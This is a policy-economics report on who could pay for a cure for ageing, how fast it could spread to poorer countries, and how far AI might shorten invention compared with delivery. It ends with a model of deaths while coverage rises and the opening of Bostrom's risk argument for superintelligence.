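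| Daily pill | 20 (HIV drugs) | 78 per cent worldwide, 85 per cent in eastern and southern Africa (HIV drugs) | Just over a fifth with their condition controlled after more than 60 years (blood pressure drugs) |
| Daily or weekly injection at home | About 100 (insulin for type 2 diabetes) | About half (insulin) | Under a tenth expected by 2030 (GLP-1 drugs for obesity) |
| Hospital procedure | Not yet reached in most countries | 70 per cent in the best country surveyed (cataract surgery) | Fewer than 1 in 600 eligible patients after two years (Casgevy) |

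## Who would pay for a cure for ageing

The treatments that spread fastest had someone ready to pay for them early. A cure for ageing would have far more patients than any of them, so whether anyone would pay for it depends heavily on the price.

### The bill at four prices

UN population figures imply that about 3.1 billion people are aged 40 or over. Intelpoint's *Nearly half of the global population* counts 2.1 billion people aged 35 to 54 and puts just over 19 per cent of the world's population at 55 or over. Adding these two groups and subtracting the roughly 600 million people aged 35 to 39 gives almost the same total.

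In 2023, the latest year in WHO's *Global Health Expenditure Database* (2025), the world spent $10.6 trillion on health, a tenth of its output. The median high-income country spent $3,038 per person and the median low-income country spent $45, according to Picci's *Health care spending is not evenly distributed* (2026).

| Price per patient per year | Cost of treating everyone over 40 | Share of world health spending | Price compared with the $45 a low-income country spends per person | Cost per inhabitant of a low-income country |
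|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $31 billion | 0.3% | a fifth | about $2 |
| $100 | $310 billion | 3% | 2 times | about $18 |
| $1,000 | $3.1 trillion | 29% | 22 times | about $180 |
| $10,000 | $31 trillion | 290% | 220 times | about $1,800 |

The last column is lower than the price because only about 18 per cent of people in low-income countries are over 40. Even so, $100 is too much for these countries. The World Bank (2025) reports that governments and donors together spent $17 a person on health there in 2024, and puts the cost of a basic package of essential services at $60. Treating everyone over 40 at $100 would use all of the $17 and leave nothing for childbirth, malaria or vaccines.

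Basu (2026) reports in *Rich countries spend 21 times more per person on healthcare than India* that low-income countries spend $125 a person on healthcare, adjusted for what money buys locally. This adjustment makes prices look less forbidding. It is right for nurses' wages but misleading for an imported drug, which a country has to buy with dollars.

The bill for a lifelong treatment would also grow. Nearly 120 million people turn 40 each year, and if the treatment worked, hardly any patients would die. After ten years there would be about 4.3 billion people over 40, and treating them all would cost over a third more than today at the same price per person. A one-off treatment would be much easier to finance. At $1,000 each, treating everyone now over 40 would cost $3.1 trillion, or $310 billion a year over ten years, and then about $120 billion a year for people reaching 40.

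### Whether the treatment would pay for itself

*In pursuit of the Longevity dividend* (Olshansky, Perry and colleagues, 2006) made an earlier, more cautious version of de Grey's claim that treatment would quickly pay for itself. It proposed slowing ageing enough to delay all its diseases by about seven years. The risk of death doubles roughly every seven years of adult life, so the delay would halve that risk at every age, and a 50-year-old would be as healthy as a 43-year-old is today. People would work and save for longer and be frail for a shorter time before they died. The article concludes that the investment "would likely pay for itself".

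Olshansky and his co-authors meant that investment to fund research. They asked the US Congress for $3 billion a year, about 1 per cent of what was then spent on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They wanted the treatment to be widely available but did not estimate the cost of giving it to everyone.

A September 2026 article, *The longevity dividend*, makes the case again with newer figures. Long-term illness keeps more than 2.6 million working-age people in Britain out of work, which costs the economy about £150 billion a year. But many of them have depression, anxiety or bad backs, which a cure for ageing might do little to help.

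*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion. Adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion, about 17 times US GDP in 2019.

The estimate measures willingness to pay, meaning how much people would give up for better health and a longer life, not money that anyone would receive. It rests on the value of a statistical life, a figure US government agencies use when weighing safety rules, which the model sets at $11.5 million for an average adult. That is several times what a typical American earns in a lifetime, because people also value their leisure and health. Of the $38 trillion, $8 trillion is the value to people not yet born. Spread over time, the ten-year gain comes to $7.2 trillion a year, about twice what the US federal government collected in 2019,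 so no tax could turn most of it into revenue.

Willingness to pay also depends on income. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues find that one extra year of life expectancy is worth 4 to 5 per cent of national output a year in a range of countries. If that ratio held in a country with output of $800 a person, the extra year would be worth $32 to $40 per person a year, compared with more than $3,000 in the United States. This measure is a reasonable guide to where a company would sell first, though not to who needs the treatment.

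In *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013) studied how delayed ageing would affect the government's budget. They simulated the health, work and medical costs of Americans over 50 until 2060. In their delayed-ageing scenario, people are less likely to fall ill or die at each age, and a 51-year-old in 2030 can expect to live 2.2 years longer. They estimate that the gain is worth $7.1 trillion over 50 years, valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000.

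Austad and colleagues describe Goldman's estimate of $7.1 trillion and the 2021 estimate of $38 trillion as 270-fold apart, apparently because they spread the first over 50 years and treated the second as a yearly sum, although both are totals. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair estimate that on similar assumptions their own figure would be about $21 trillion, three times Goldman's.

In Goldman's simulation, public spending goes up. Medicare spends less on each old person, but there are 6.9 per cent more old people in 2060, all drawing benefits. The deficit in the main programmes for older people is about $420 billion larger that year, and health care accounts for 70 per cent of the increase. Raising the age of eligibility to 68, from 65 for Medicare and 67 for the state pension, would more than cancel that increase.

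The simulation also assumes that the treatment is free. At $1,000 per person a year, treating the 113 million Americans over 65 in the scenario would add $113 billion a year. Goldman later told the Alliance for Aging Research's *Aging and the U.S. Population* (2016) that the benefits would be at least ten times the costs, but that delayed ageing would not pay for itself through lower health spending, "quite the contrary". He expected insurers to refuse to cover such a pill because healthy people would be taking it, so "only a select few would get access". A 2003 law set a precedent by keeping Medicare from paying for drugs used only for weight loss.

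A full cure would increase both the possible savings and the possible costs to governments. The average retired American receives roughly $25,000 a year from the state pension, and Medicare spends roughly $16,000 a year on each person it covers. If a rejuvenated 75-year-old gave up both and found a job, the government would save money even if the treatment cost $10,000 a year. If she kept her pension, the government might be paying it for a thousand years. So for rich countries, the retirement rules matter more than the price of the drug. Voters might accept later retirement in return for treatment. Goldman and his co-authors suggest this when they argue that better health would make a higher pension age easier to defend. The saving also depends on whether people in their 70s and 80s can find jobs.

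### Why a poor state would save little

People aged 65 and over make up 21 per cent of Europe's population and 29.7 per cent of Japan's, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World’s* (2026). In low-income countries they make up about 3 per cent, and the International Labour Organization finds that fewer than a quarter of old people there get any pension, so governments there have little old-age spending to cut.

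Governments of low-income countries spent about $10 a person of their own money on health in 2023, according to the World Bank (2024). If a cure made half of that spending unnecessary, which is a generous assumption, it would save $5 a person. Treating everyone over 40 at $100 each would cost $18 per person in the population. At $10 each, it would cost less than $2 and might pay for itself.

Economic growth would help pay for treatment, but slowly. A healthy 45-year-old farmer who starts treatment produces no more next year than she would have without it. The extra work comes 15 or 20 years later, and her government will collect little tax on it, since most people in poor countries work informally.

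Health programmes that offer good value have often failed to attract funding. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* cites an estimate that spending an extra $140 billion on chronic diseases in poorer countries between 2023 and 2030 would prevent 39 million deaths and bring benefits worth 19 times the cost. The package includes treatment for high blood pressure, which most patients still do not have under control.

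### Patents, price controls and launch lags

Whoever pays for a drug, a company must first decide to sell it in their country. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016), in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, tracked 642 drugs that first went on sale between 1983 and 2002, in up to 76 countries. Ten years after its first sale anywhere, a drug was on sale in only 41 per cent of those countries on average. It took nine years for a quarter of new drugs to reach a typical low-income country, four for a middle-income country and two for a high-income one. Important drugs spread faster, but it still took six years for a quarter of those on the FDA's fast track to reach a typical low-income country, compared with one year for a high-income one.

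Their explanation is that entering a country has a fixed cost, for registration, local trials and a sales network, which a company has to earn back while its patent lasts. In simplified form, it launches if:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \beta^{k}\,\pi \;\geq\; \sigma$$

Here $\pi$ is the yearly profit in that country, $T-t$ is the number of years left on the patent, $\beta$ is a discount factor a little below 1, and $\sigma$ is the cost of entry. The longer a company waits, the fewer profitable years remain, so a company that does not launch a drug there early may never do so.

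Patents therefore make drugs arrive sooner, and price controls make them arrive later. The table gives the estimated time for a quarter of new drugs to reach a low-income country under different rules. The second method is meant to correct for the possibility that countries choose their rules for reasons that also affect drug launches.

| Rules in the country | Years, main method | Years, second method |
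|---|---|---|
| No patents and no price controls | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Long patents on the drug itself | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Strict price controls, no patents | 11.4 | 19.8 |

Both methods give effects in the same direction, but their size is very uncertain. The data are also old. Most countries now grant 20-year patents, so there is less left to gain from strengthening patent protection.

A cure for ageing should arrive sooner than these drugs did, because its market would be large almost everywhere. Malawi has about three million people over 40. If a company made $5 a year on each of them, it would earn $15 million a year, far more than it costs to register a drug there. But a launch can do little for most patients. Cockburn and colleagues found that drugs arrived earlier in countries with greater income inequality, probably because those countries had a wealthy elite who could buy them. They also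 point out that the policies that bring a drug sooner raise its price.

Companies also delay launches in poorer countries because many governments set what they will pay by looking at prices abroad, and companies fear that rich governments will insist on the lower price. In 2025 the United States began pressing companies to match the lowest price in other rich countries. It left poorer countries out of the comparison, so a company could still charge them less without cutting its American price.

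### Compulsory licences and purchase commitments

If the patent holder charges too much, a government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make the drug without the owner's consent if it pays the owner a royalty. In 2012 India did this for the cancer drug sorafenib, and the price fell by 97 per cent, from about 280,000 rupees a month to 8,800. The threat of a licence also helps governments bargain, but issuing one can bring retaliation. After Thailand licensed copies of several drugs in 2006 and 2007, the American company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell new medicines there.

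The countries that most need cheap copies often have no factory to make them. World Trade Organization rules let the least developed countries ignore drug patents until 2033, and since 2003 they have also allowed a country with factories to make copies under licence for one without. The 2003 change has led to only one shipment programme. Canada passed the necessary law in 2004, and Apotex delivered HIV drugs to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. A licence also gives only the right to make a drug, not the know-how. Lacking the know-how could add years of delay for a gene therapy, though it hardly matters for a tablet, which a competent chemist can work out how to copy.

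Donors can avoid a fight over patents with an advance market commitment, which the economist Michael Kremer helped to develop. They agree to top up the price of the first doses if the company then sells at a low fixed price for years. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion on these terms for the pneumococcal vaccine, and companies agreed to charge poor countries no more than $3.50 a dose. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that coverage in those countries caught up with the world average five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such deal. Rich customers would give companies enough incentive to invent a cure for ageing, but a commitment would help get enough factories built before rich countries had bought everything. The idea has an influential supporter in Kremer, who is now the World Bank's chief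 economist (International Health Policies, 2026).

Kremer also proposed, in 1998, that governments buy a patent and let anyone use the invention. If a cure earned its owner $900 billion a year for the 12 years left on its patent, the patent would be worth about $8 trillion today at a 5 per cent discount rate, or three-quarters of a year's world health spending.

### Rich voters as customers and competitors

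Most people with HIV live in poor countries, and patients and activists had to persuade rich governments to pay for treatment that few of their voters needed. A cure for ageing would have about 750 million potential patients in high-income countries alone. Their demand would pay for factories, attract competitors and give manufacturers experience that lowers costs, so poor countries would benefit from a rich-country market much larger than the one for HIV drugs.

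Until there was enough of the cure for everybody, people would compete for it. Suppose manufacturers could supply 100 million patients at launch and sold to rich countries first. If capacity doubled every year, high-income countries would have enough after about three years and the whole world after five. If capacity grew by 25 per cent a year, it would take 9 years and 15 years. When supply is short, the wait depends mainly on how fast manufacturers can expand capacity, which in turn depends on whether the treatment is a simple tablet or living cells.

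Rich countries would also have less reason to help than they did with HIV and Covid-19. Those diseases spread across borders, which gave donors a selfish motive for treating people abroad, but ageing is not contagious. Migration might give them another selfish motive. If people could stay young in Germany but not in Ghana, many would want to move, and German voters might prefer to pay for treatment in Ghana.

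### Aid after the cuts

Aid paid for 32 per cent of health spending in low-income countries in 2023, according to WHO's *From Surge to Slowdown* (2025). WHO calculated that a 40 per cent cut in this aid would leave a gap larger than everything these countries' governments spend on health themselves. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimated that health aid fell by about a fifth in 2025, to $39 billion.

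The cuts have continued in 2026. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that Britain made the largest this year, while Japan gave more. In August, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that the German government planned further reductions for 2027 while increasing defence spending. The poorest countries' share of health aid has also fallen, from close to 70 per cent in the early 2000s to less than 40 per cent now, according to the Center for Global Development's *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries*.

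Their own governments are poorly placed to fill the gap. WHO's *State of Health Financing Globally 2026*, due out on 12 December 2026, warns that government revenue is growing more slowly than the economy, debt servicing costs are rising and many lower-income countries still give health a low priority.

About 130 million people over 40 live in low-income countries. Treating them at $100 per person a year would cost $13 billion annually, a third of all health aid, and donors would have to pay it indefinitely. At $10 per person it would cost $1.3 billion a year, which today's donors could afford.

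### The prices at which money would not be the obstacle

One way to judge what countries could afford is to assume each spends a tenth of its pooled health money on the cure. Pooled money is what governments, insurers and donors pay, leaving out what patients pay themselves. A tenth is arbitrary, but it is close to the share of US health spending that goes on prescription drugs from pharmacies. The figures for the two richer groups of countries are rough estimates. Those for the two poorer groups are the World Bank's, and the lower-middle-income figure leaves out donors.

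| Countries | People over 40 | Pooled health money per inhabitant | Affordable price per patient per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 750 million | $5,100 | about $1,000 | $750 billion |
| Upper-middle-income | 1.25 billion | $430 | about $100 | $125 billion |
| Lower-middle-income | 950 million | $55 | about $20 | $19 billion |
| Low-income | 130 million | $17 | about $10 | $1.3 billion |

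If every country paid the same price, cost would not prevent fast access at $10 a year. At $100, countries with about two billion people over 40 could pay, and the other 1.1 billion would depend on donors or their own savings. At $1,000, only rich countries could afford to treat everyone over 40, and an upper-middle-income country would have to spend all its pooled health money to do so. At $10,000, not even rich countries could treat everyone over 40, and they might offer the cure only to people old enough to draw pensions, because treating them would save the most.

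If companies charged each group the price in the table, they would earn nearly $900 billion a year, 84 per cent of it from rich countries. Low-income countries would provide only about 0.1 per cent of revenue, so companies would lose almost nothing by treating people there free, provided that the doses cost little to make and were not resold in rich countries.

Making and delivering the treatment would still cost something, and $10 is a very low price. HIV drugs, the great success of price-cutting in global health, cost $35 a year, not counting nurses' pay. At that price, the drug alone would cost $4.6 billion a year for everyone over 40 in low-income countries. Some blood pressure pills already sell for less than $10, so a simple tablet could too, but an injected protein probably could not.

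The cost of production also limits how much patents can matter. If a tablet cost $5 a year to make but sold for $1,000, poor countries would at worst wait 10 to 15 years for the patent to expire, and a licence or a purchase commitment could shorten the wait. If a treatment cost $1,000 a year to make, copies would cost at least that much, and most of the world would have to wait for a cheaper way to make it.

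## Whether distribution is easier than invention

A simple tablet against ageing could be cheap enough for every country to afford, and many people who expect fast access think inventing it is the hard part. "Easier" can mean taking less money and talent or taking less time, and a treatment can be easier to distribute than to invent in one sense but harder in the other.

### Money, talent and time

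Distribution often costs more than invention. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that bringing a new drug to market cost a company a median of about $1 billion, counting the drugs that failed. Egypt's hepatitis C campaign cost about $4 for each person tested. At that price, reaching five billion adults once would cost $20 billion, or 20 times as much as inventing a typical drug. The gap is much wider for a lifelong treatment. Even at $10 per person a year, treating everyone over 40 would cost $31 billion a year. A cure for ageing would probably cost far more to invent than a typical drug, but research spending would eventually end, while spending on treatment would continue.

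Distributing a cure takes fewer people with rare talent than inventing one, at least if the treatment is simple. A nurse who gave 40 injections a day could treat about 10,000 people in a year, so half a million nurses could reach five billion adults in that time. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 30 million nurses in the world. But nurses, roads and refrigerators are scarcest where many of the patients live.

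The table compares how long invention and distribution take. It counts invention from the year researchers identified the virus to the first sale of a treatment or vaccine, so it leaves out the earlier science they relied on.

| Treatment | Years to invent | Years from first sale until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 1 | About 1 |
| HIV drug combinations | 13 | 20 |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | About 16 | About 24 |
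| HPV vaccine | 23 | Not yet, after 19 |
| Hepatitis C tablets | 24 | Not yet, after 11 |

Distribution took longer than invention for HIV drugs and the hepatitis B vaccine, and it may yet do so for the last two. One reason is that invention is complete once the first team succeeds, while distribution has to succeed separately in about 200 countries, and the last patients wait for the slowest health system.

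Researchers have worked on ageing for decades without producing a treatment, so invention is a bigger obstacle than distribution today. That might change if AI speeds up research.

### What research on child deaths suggests

In *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact*, Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007) divided research on child deaths into work on improving medical technology and work on getting it to people. They found that 97 per cent of grants went to improving technology. The grants came from the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, according to *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*. Leroy and colleagues estimated that the new technologies could cut child deaths by 22 per cent, a third of the reduction that full use of existing ones would achieve.

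An earlier estimate is consistent with this ratio. In *How many child deaths can we prevent this year?* (2003), Jones, Steketee and colleagues calculated that the world could prevent 63 per cent of child deaths if every family had access to proven measures. Most of these measures then reached fewer than half of the children who needed them. If the estimate is right, closing about a third of this gap in access would have saved as many children as all the new technologies together.

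The figure of 97 per cent covers research grants from two funders, and it shows that very few researchers were studying how to reach more people. It does not mean that the world spends 32 times as much on invention as on delivery, because health ministries and aid agencies pay for most delivery out of other budgets. Full use of existing technology is also an ideal that no country has reached.

Experts who ranked research by its likely benefit wanted more work on delivery. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports that in 2009 WHO asked dozens of them to score research questions on the five main causes of child death, and studies of health policy and health systems scored highest. The consultant who ran the exercises thinks this was unsurprising, given how urgent the problem was. A similar exercise in South Africa ranked the development of an HIV vaccine only 37th. Such rankings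 favour work that brings benefits soon, so a cure for ageing would rank low however valuable it was.

Existing treatments could still prevent millions of deaths. In the broadest recent estimate, Margaret Kruk and colleagues (2018) compared death rates in 137 low- and middle-income countries in 2016 with those in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. They calculated that 8.6 million people a year died of conditions that health care could have treated. About 3.6 million of these people never got care, and 5 million got care too poor to save them.

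For ageing, though, the comparison that Leroy and colleagues made favours invention over better delivery. If everyone had a cure, it would prevent about 40 to 50 million deaths a year, roughly five times as many as perfect use of today's medicine. A cure that reached only about a fifth of the people who needed it could therefore save as many lives as perfect use of today's medicine. Both estimates include some of the same deaths, such as heart attacks at 60, but the difference is too large for the overlap to matter much. Better delivery is no substitute for inventing a cure, because existing medicine cannot do what the cure would do.

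### Inventions that remove delivery problems

A better invention can be easier to deliver, so invention and distribution are not entirely separate problems. Families had to dip early insecticide-treated bed nets in fresh insecticide every six to twelve months, and most did not. Around 2000, manufacturers began to build the insecticide into the fibres, so a net kept working for about three years. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, and attributed 68 per cent of them to nets.

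Vaccines offer similar examples. Health workers could keep the meningitis A vaccine out of the refrigerator for up to four days, which made it much easier to take to villages. In 2022 WHO advised that one dose of HPV vaccine protects girls about as well as two, so countries could halve the doses and the visits. Leroy and colleagues counted work on improving an old technology as technology research, so some of the 97 per cent of grants they put in that category may have paid for changes like these.

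Such improvements take time. The advice on a single HPV dose came 16 years after the first licence, and the tablet version of Wegovy came more than four years after the injection. If AI made research much cheaper, companies could afford to look for a tablet at the start, instead of selling the first version that worked. This is perhaps the best reason to think that faster invention would also mean faster access. But even a simple treatment may not reach everyone, since half of the children who need oral rehydration salts don't get them, and those are about as simple as a treatment can be.

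### If AI does the inventing

Suppose a cure needs 25 more years of laboratory research, 10 years of trials and 20 years to reach half of the people who need it. These invented figures illustrate how the bottleneck would move if AI sped up only some stages.

| What AI speeds up | Research | Trials | Distribution | Total years | Distribution's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 10 | 20 | 55 | 36% |
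| Research tenfold | 2.5 | 10 | 20 | 32.5 | 62% |
| Research tenfold, trials twofold | 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 27.5 | 73% |
| Research tenfold, trials and distribution twofold | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 57% |

Faster research saves 22.5 years in this example. After that, even instant research would save only another 2.5 years, while halving distribution time would save 10.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion, as Schumpeter did. They argue that diffusion can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, which took "decades, not years" for earlier general-purpose technologies. Their main example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to rebuild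 their plants around production lines and retrain their workers.

Safety concerns slow diffusion further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mistakes like this, and the rules that guard against them, to keep AI spreading slowly wherever errors are dangerous. They also say that society will not, and should not, let drug testing expand as fast as AI could design the experiments. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because AI's benefits arrive only when people use it.

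Their essay is about the spread of AI, and only part of it applies to a medicine. A factory owner had to rebuild a plant to benefit from electricity, but a patient only has to swallow a tablet. Tens of millions of Americans were taking GLP-1 drugs within a few years of Wegovy's launch, without hospitals having to reorganise. The argument applies better where a cure would need a new service for healthy adults, and it applies best to clinical trials.

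Critics of the idea that AI will soon cure ageing argue that AI systems learned to write from billions of pages of text, but no comparable record exists of how human bodies respond to treatment over decades. Developers can also judge a chatbot's answer within seconds, whereas the side effects of an ageing drug might take years to appear. Optimists reply that AI could learn from huge numbers of experiments on human tissue and short-lived animals. Those experiments would help to find a cure, but regulators would still want evidence from people. If early patients died unexpectedly, the public might also refuse a later version even if it was safe.

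The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, AI can help to train the workers needed to deliver a new technology, such as the nurses who would give a cure. It can also help to plan shipments and answer patients' questions. The past may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a cure would spread, provided that AI reaches the places where delivery is weakest.

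### How fast and how evenly AI has spread

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools within three years, a faster uptake than that of the internet or the personal computer. Most users needed only a phone and a connection they already had. The networks behind those phones had taken decades to build, and about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

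In the newest figures, for April to June 2026, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people, about a billion, used generative AI, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026) ("Microsoft report"), a Chinese news article. The share was 28.8 per cent in the global North and 16.2 per cent in the global South. Three months earlier, the shares were 27.5 and 15.4 per cent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

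The gap between North and South widened by half a percentage point, although use grew at about the same proportional rate in both. Use in the South rose by 0.8 points in three months, or 3.2 points a year. Electricity spread faster than that in Rwanda and Kenya after 2010, and at this pace use in the South would not reach 50% until about 2037. Growth could speed up, as it usually does early in an S-curve.

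Differences between countries are larger still. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), a Thai news report, puts the share of people using generative AI at 64.3 per cent in Singapore, 33 per cent in the United States and 13.4 per cent in Thailand. Microsoft estimated these figures from its own usage data, adjusting for how many people in each country use other companies' devices. Someone who tried a chatbot once in the three months counts the same as someone who used it every day.

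Data on AI use point to a wider gap. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) adds up each country's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI, per person of working age. The top 20 countries' share of the total rose from 45 to 48 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Within the United States, use became less concentrated, and Anthropic expects use per person to even out between states in five to nine years. Anthropic also found that conversations were successful more often, by three to five percentage points, among people who had used Claude for at least six months. If this is because people get better at using AI with practice, countries that start late would gain less from it at first.

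International Monetary Fund economists Fan and Nguyen (2026) used the same data to estimate how much labour AI saves, and found that in developing economies almost all of the value came from a small group of professionals. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* blames weak electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. It advises poorer countries to adapt cheap AI tools for particular tasks and local languages. Many of the same weaknesses would make a medicine harder to deliver, so AI is likely to be least available where a cure would be hardest to deliver.

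### AI in clinics and supply chains

The best evidence on AI in poor countries' clinics comes from Penda Health, a Nairobi company that runs a network of clinics. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda had tried software that followed fixed rules, but the software could not cope with the variety of patients. An early version of its AI tool commented only when a clinician clicked a button, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The next version, AI Consult, which Penda tested with OpenAI, checks the notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes, and the clinician decides what to do. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that, in a study of nearly 40,000 visits, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent.

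A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes how researchers assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without it, followed 9,691 patients for 14 days, and counted treatment failures, such as deaths or symptoms that had not cleared up.

In a primary care trial sponsored by the charity PATH, treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians used AI and 2.0 per cent of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The researchers concluded that the AI was safe and that any benefit was probably modest. But Michigan Public (2026) reports that a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians using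 the AI made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The AI cost 4 cents a patient. Bilal Mateen of PATH said that treatment failures are too rare in primary care to measure easily, and that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as this one.

At 4 cents a patient, even the poorest health system could afford the software. But the trial took place in clinics that already had computers and electronic records, and the AI advised their existing staff. The trial's results are evidence about the quality of care, and Kruk and colleagues attribute more deaths to poor care than to lack of access. The trial provides little evidence about how to treat people who live far from any clinic.

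AI can already replace some missing specialists. Many poor districts have an X-ray machine but no radiologist. Since 2021 WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over. If a treatment for ageing needed regular scans or blood tests, software could help interpret those too.

The most encouraging results concern medical supplies. Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with the government of Sierra Leone on a system that predicts which medicines each clinic will need and divides the limited stock between them. They estimated that patients' use of those medicines rose by about 19 per cent in the districts that adopted it. In Rwanda, autonomous drones have carried blood to hospitals since 2016. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues reported in 2022 that the hospitals they served threw away 67 per cent less expired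 blood.

AI also saves time on paperwork. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how WHO's Africa office now uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for antenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team learned of the gap much sooner than it would have from paper registers, but people still have to find out why the women did not come back and act on it.

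### The steps that AI has shortened

AI has shortened the search for drugs. In 2019, for example, Insilico Medicine started the project that led to rentosertib, the lung drug that appeared to lower patients' biological age. It had a candidate ready by early 2021, in about 18 months instead of the usual three or four years.

Testing Insilico's drug in people has taken about as long as testing any other drug. Trials began in late 2021. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had treated the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, around 2030, if all goes well. AI would then have saved about two years out of a total of twelve or thirteen.

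Rentosertib would be approved for lung scarring rather than ageing, and the launch lag would begin only after that approval. If it reached low-income countries no faster than earlier fast-track drugs did, a 2036 launch in Malawi would be early.

AI might shorten trials indirectly, if Amodei is right that it will find drugs with effects large enough for small studies to detect. But a trial in a slow disease still has to last long enough for untreated patients to get worse, which for lung scarring usually means about a year. A trial of an anti-ageing drug would have to last longer.

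There is much less evidence that AI has shortened the stages after approval. A new drug factory typically takes three to five years to build and get approved, and no one has yet shown that AI can cut this substantially. Each country's regulator still makes its own decision, and its finance ministry still has to find the money. AI can draft the applications and budgets, but a government that does not regard the treatment as a priority can ignore them.

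On present evidence, AI would bring forward a cure's invention by more than it would shorten the wait that follows. The best reason to think this could change is the result from Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, where better planning got more medicine to patients. A national programme would provide stronger evidence if AI helped it raise coverage of something like blood pressure treatment by more than the four or five percentage points a year that the best campaigns have managed without AI.

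## What a delay in access would cost in lives

AI may shorten the search for a cure by more than it shortens the wait for treatment, and people would keep dying of ageing while they waited. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many.

### Deaths while coverage rises

About 62 million people die each year. On de Grey's estimate two-thirds of them, or about 41.3 million, die of ageing. Suppose a cure goes on sale and coverage rises in a straight line from nobody to everybody over $T$ years. On average, half of the people who need the cure lack it during those years, so the number who die waiting is:

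$$\text{deaths} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 41.3 \text{ million} \times T$$

| Years until everyone has the cure | Deaths from ageing in the meantime |
|---|---|
| 5 | 103 million |
| 10 | 207 million |
| 20 | 413 million |
| 40 | 827 million |

The last figure is about a tenth of everyone now alive.

Real coverage follows something closer to an S-curve, but if the curve is symmetrical, the total number of deaths is still about 41 million times the number of years until half of people have the treatment. If a cure took 24 years to reach half, as the hepatitis B vaccine did, about a billion people would die waiting. Inventing a cure a year earlier would save about 41 million lives, and so would getting it to half the world a year earlier. The death toll is therefore as strong a reason to care about delivery as it is to speed up research.

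The model leaves out several things that would change the totals:

- **Who goes first.** It assumes that people get the treatment regardless of their age. People aged 65 and over are about a tenth of the world's population but account for more than half of all deaths, so treating them first could cut the ten-year total by more than half. If companies sold first to healthy 40-year-olds who could pay, the total would be higher than in the table.
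- **Population ageing.** The number of deaths each year will rise as populations grow older, so the 40-year figure is probably too low.
- **The share due to ageing.** The range of 110,000 to 140,000 deaths a day would give 200 to 255 million deaths over ten years.
- **People never reached.** If coverage stopped at 85 per cent, as it has for the DTP vaccine, about six million people a year would go on dying of ageing.
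- **How well it works.** The model assumes that treatment prevents every death from ageing as soon as a person receives it.

### Bostrom's test

Bostrom uses the death toll to argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be worth a very large risk. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives them 1,400. If it fails, which has a probability of $x$, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

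$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

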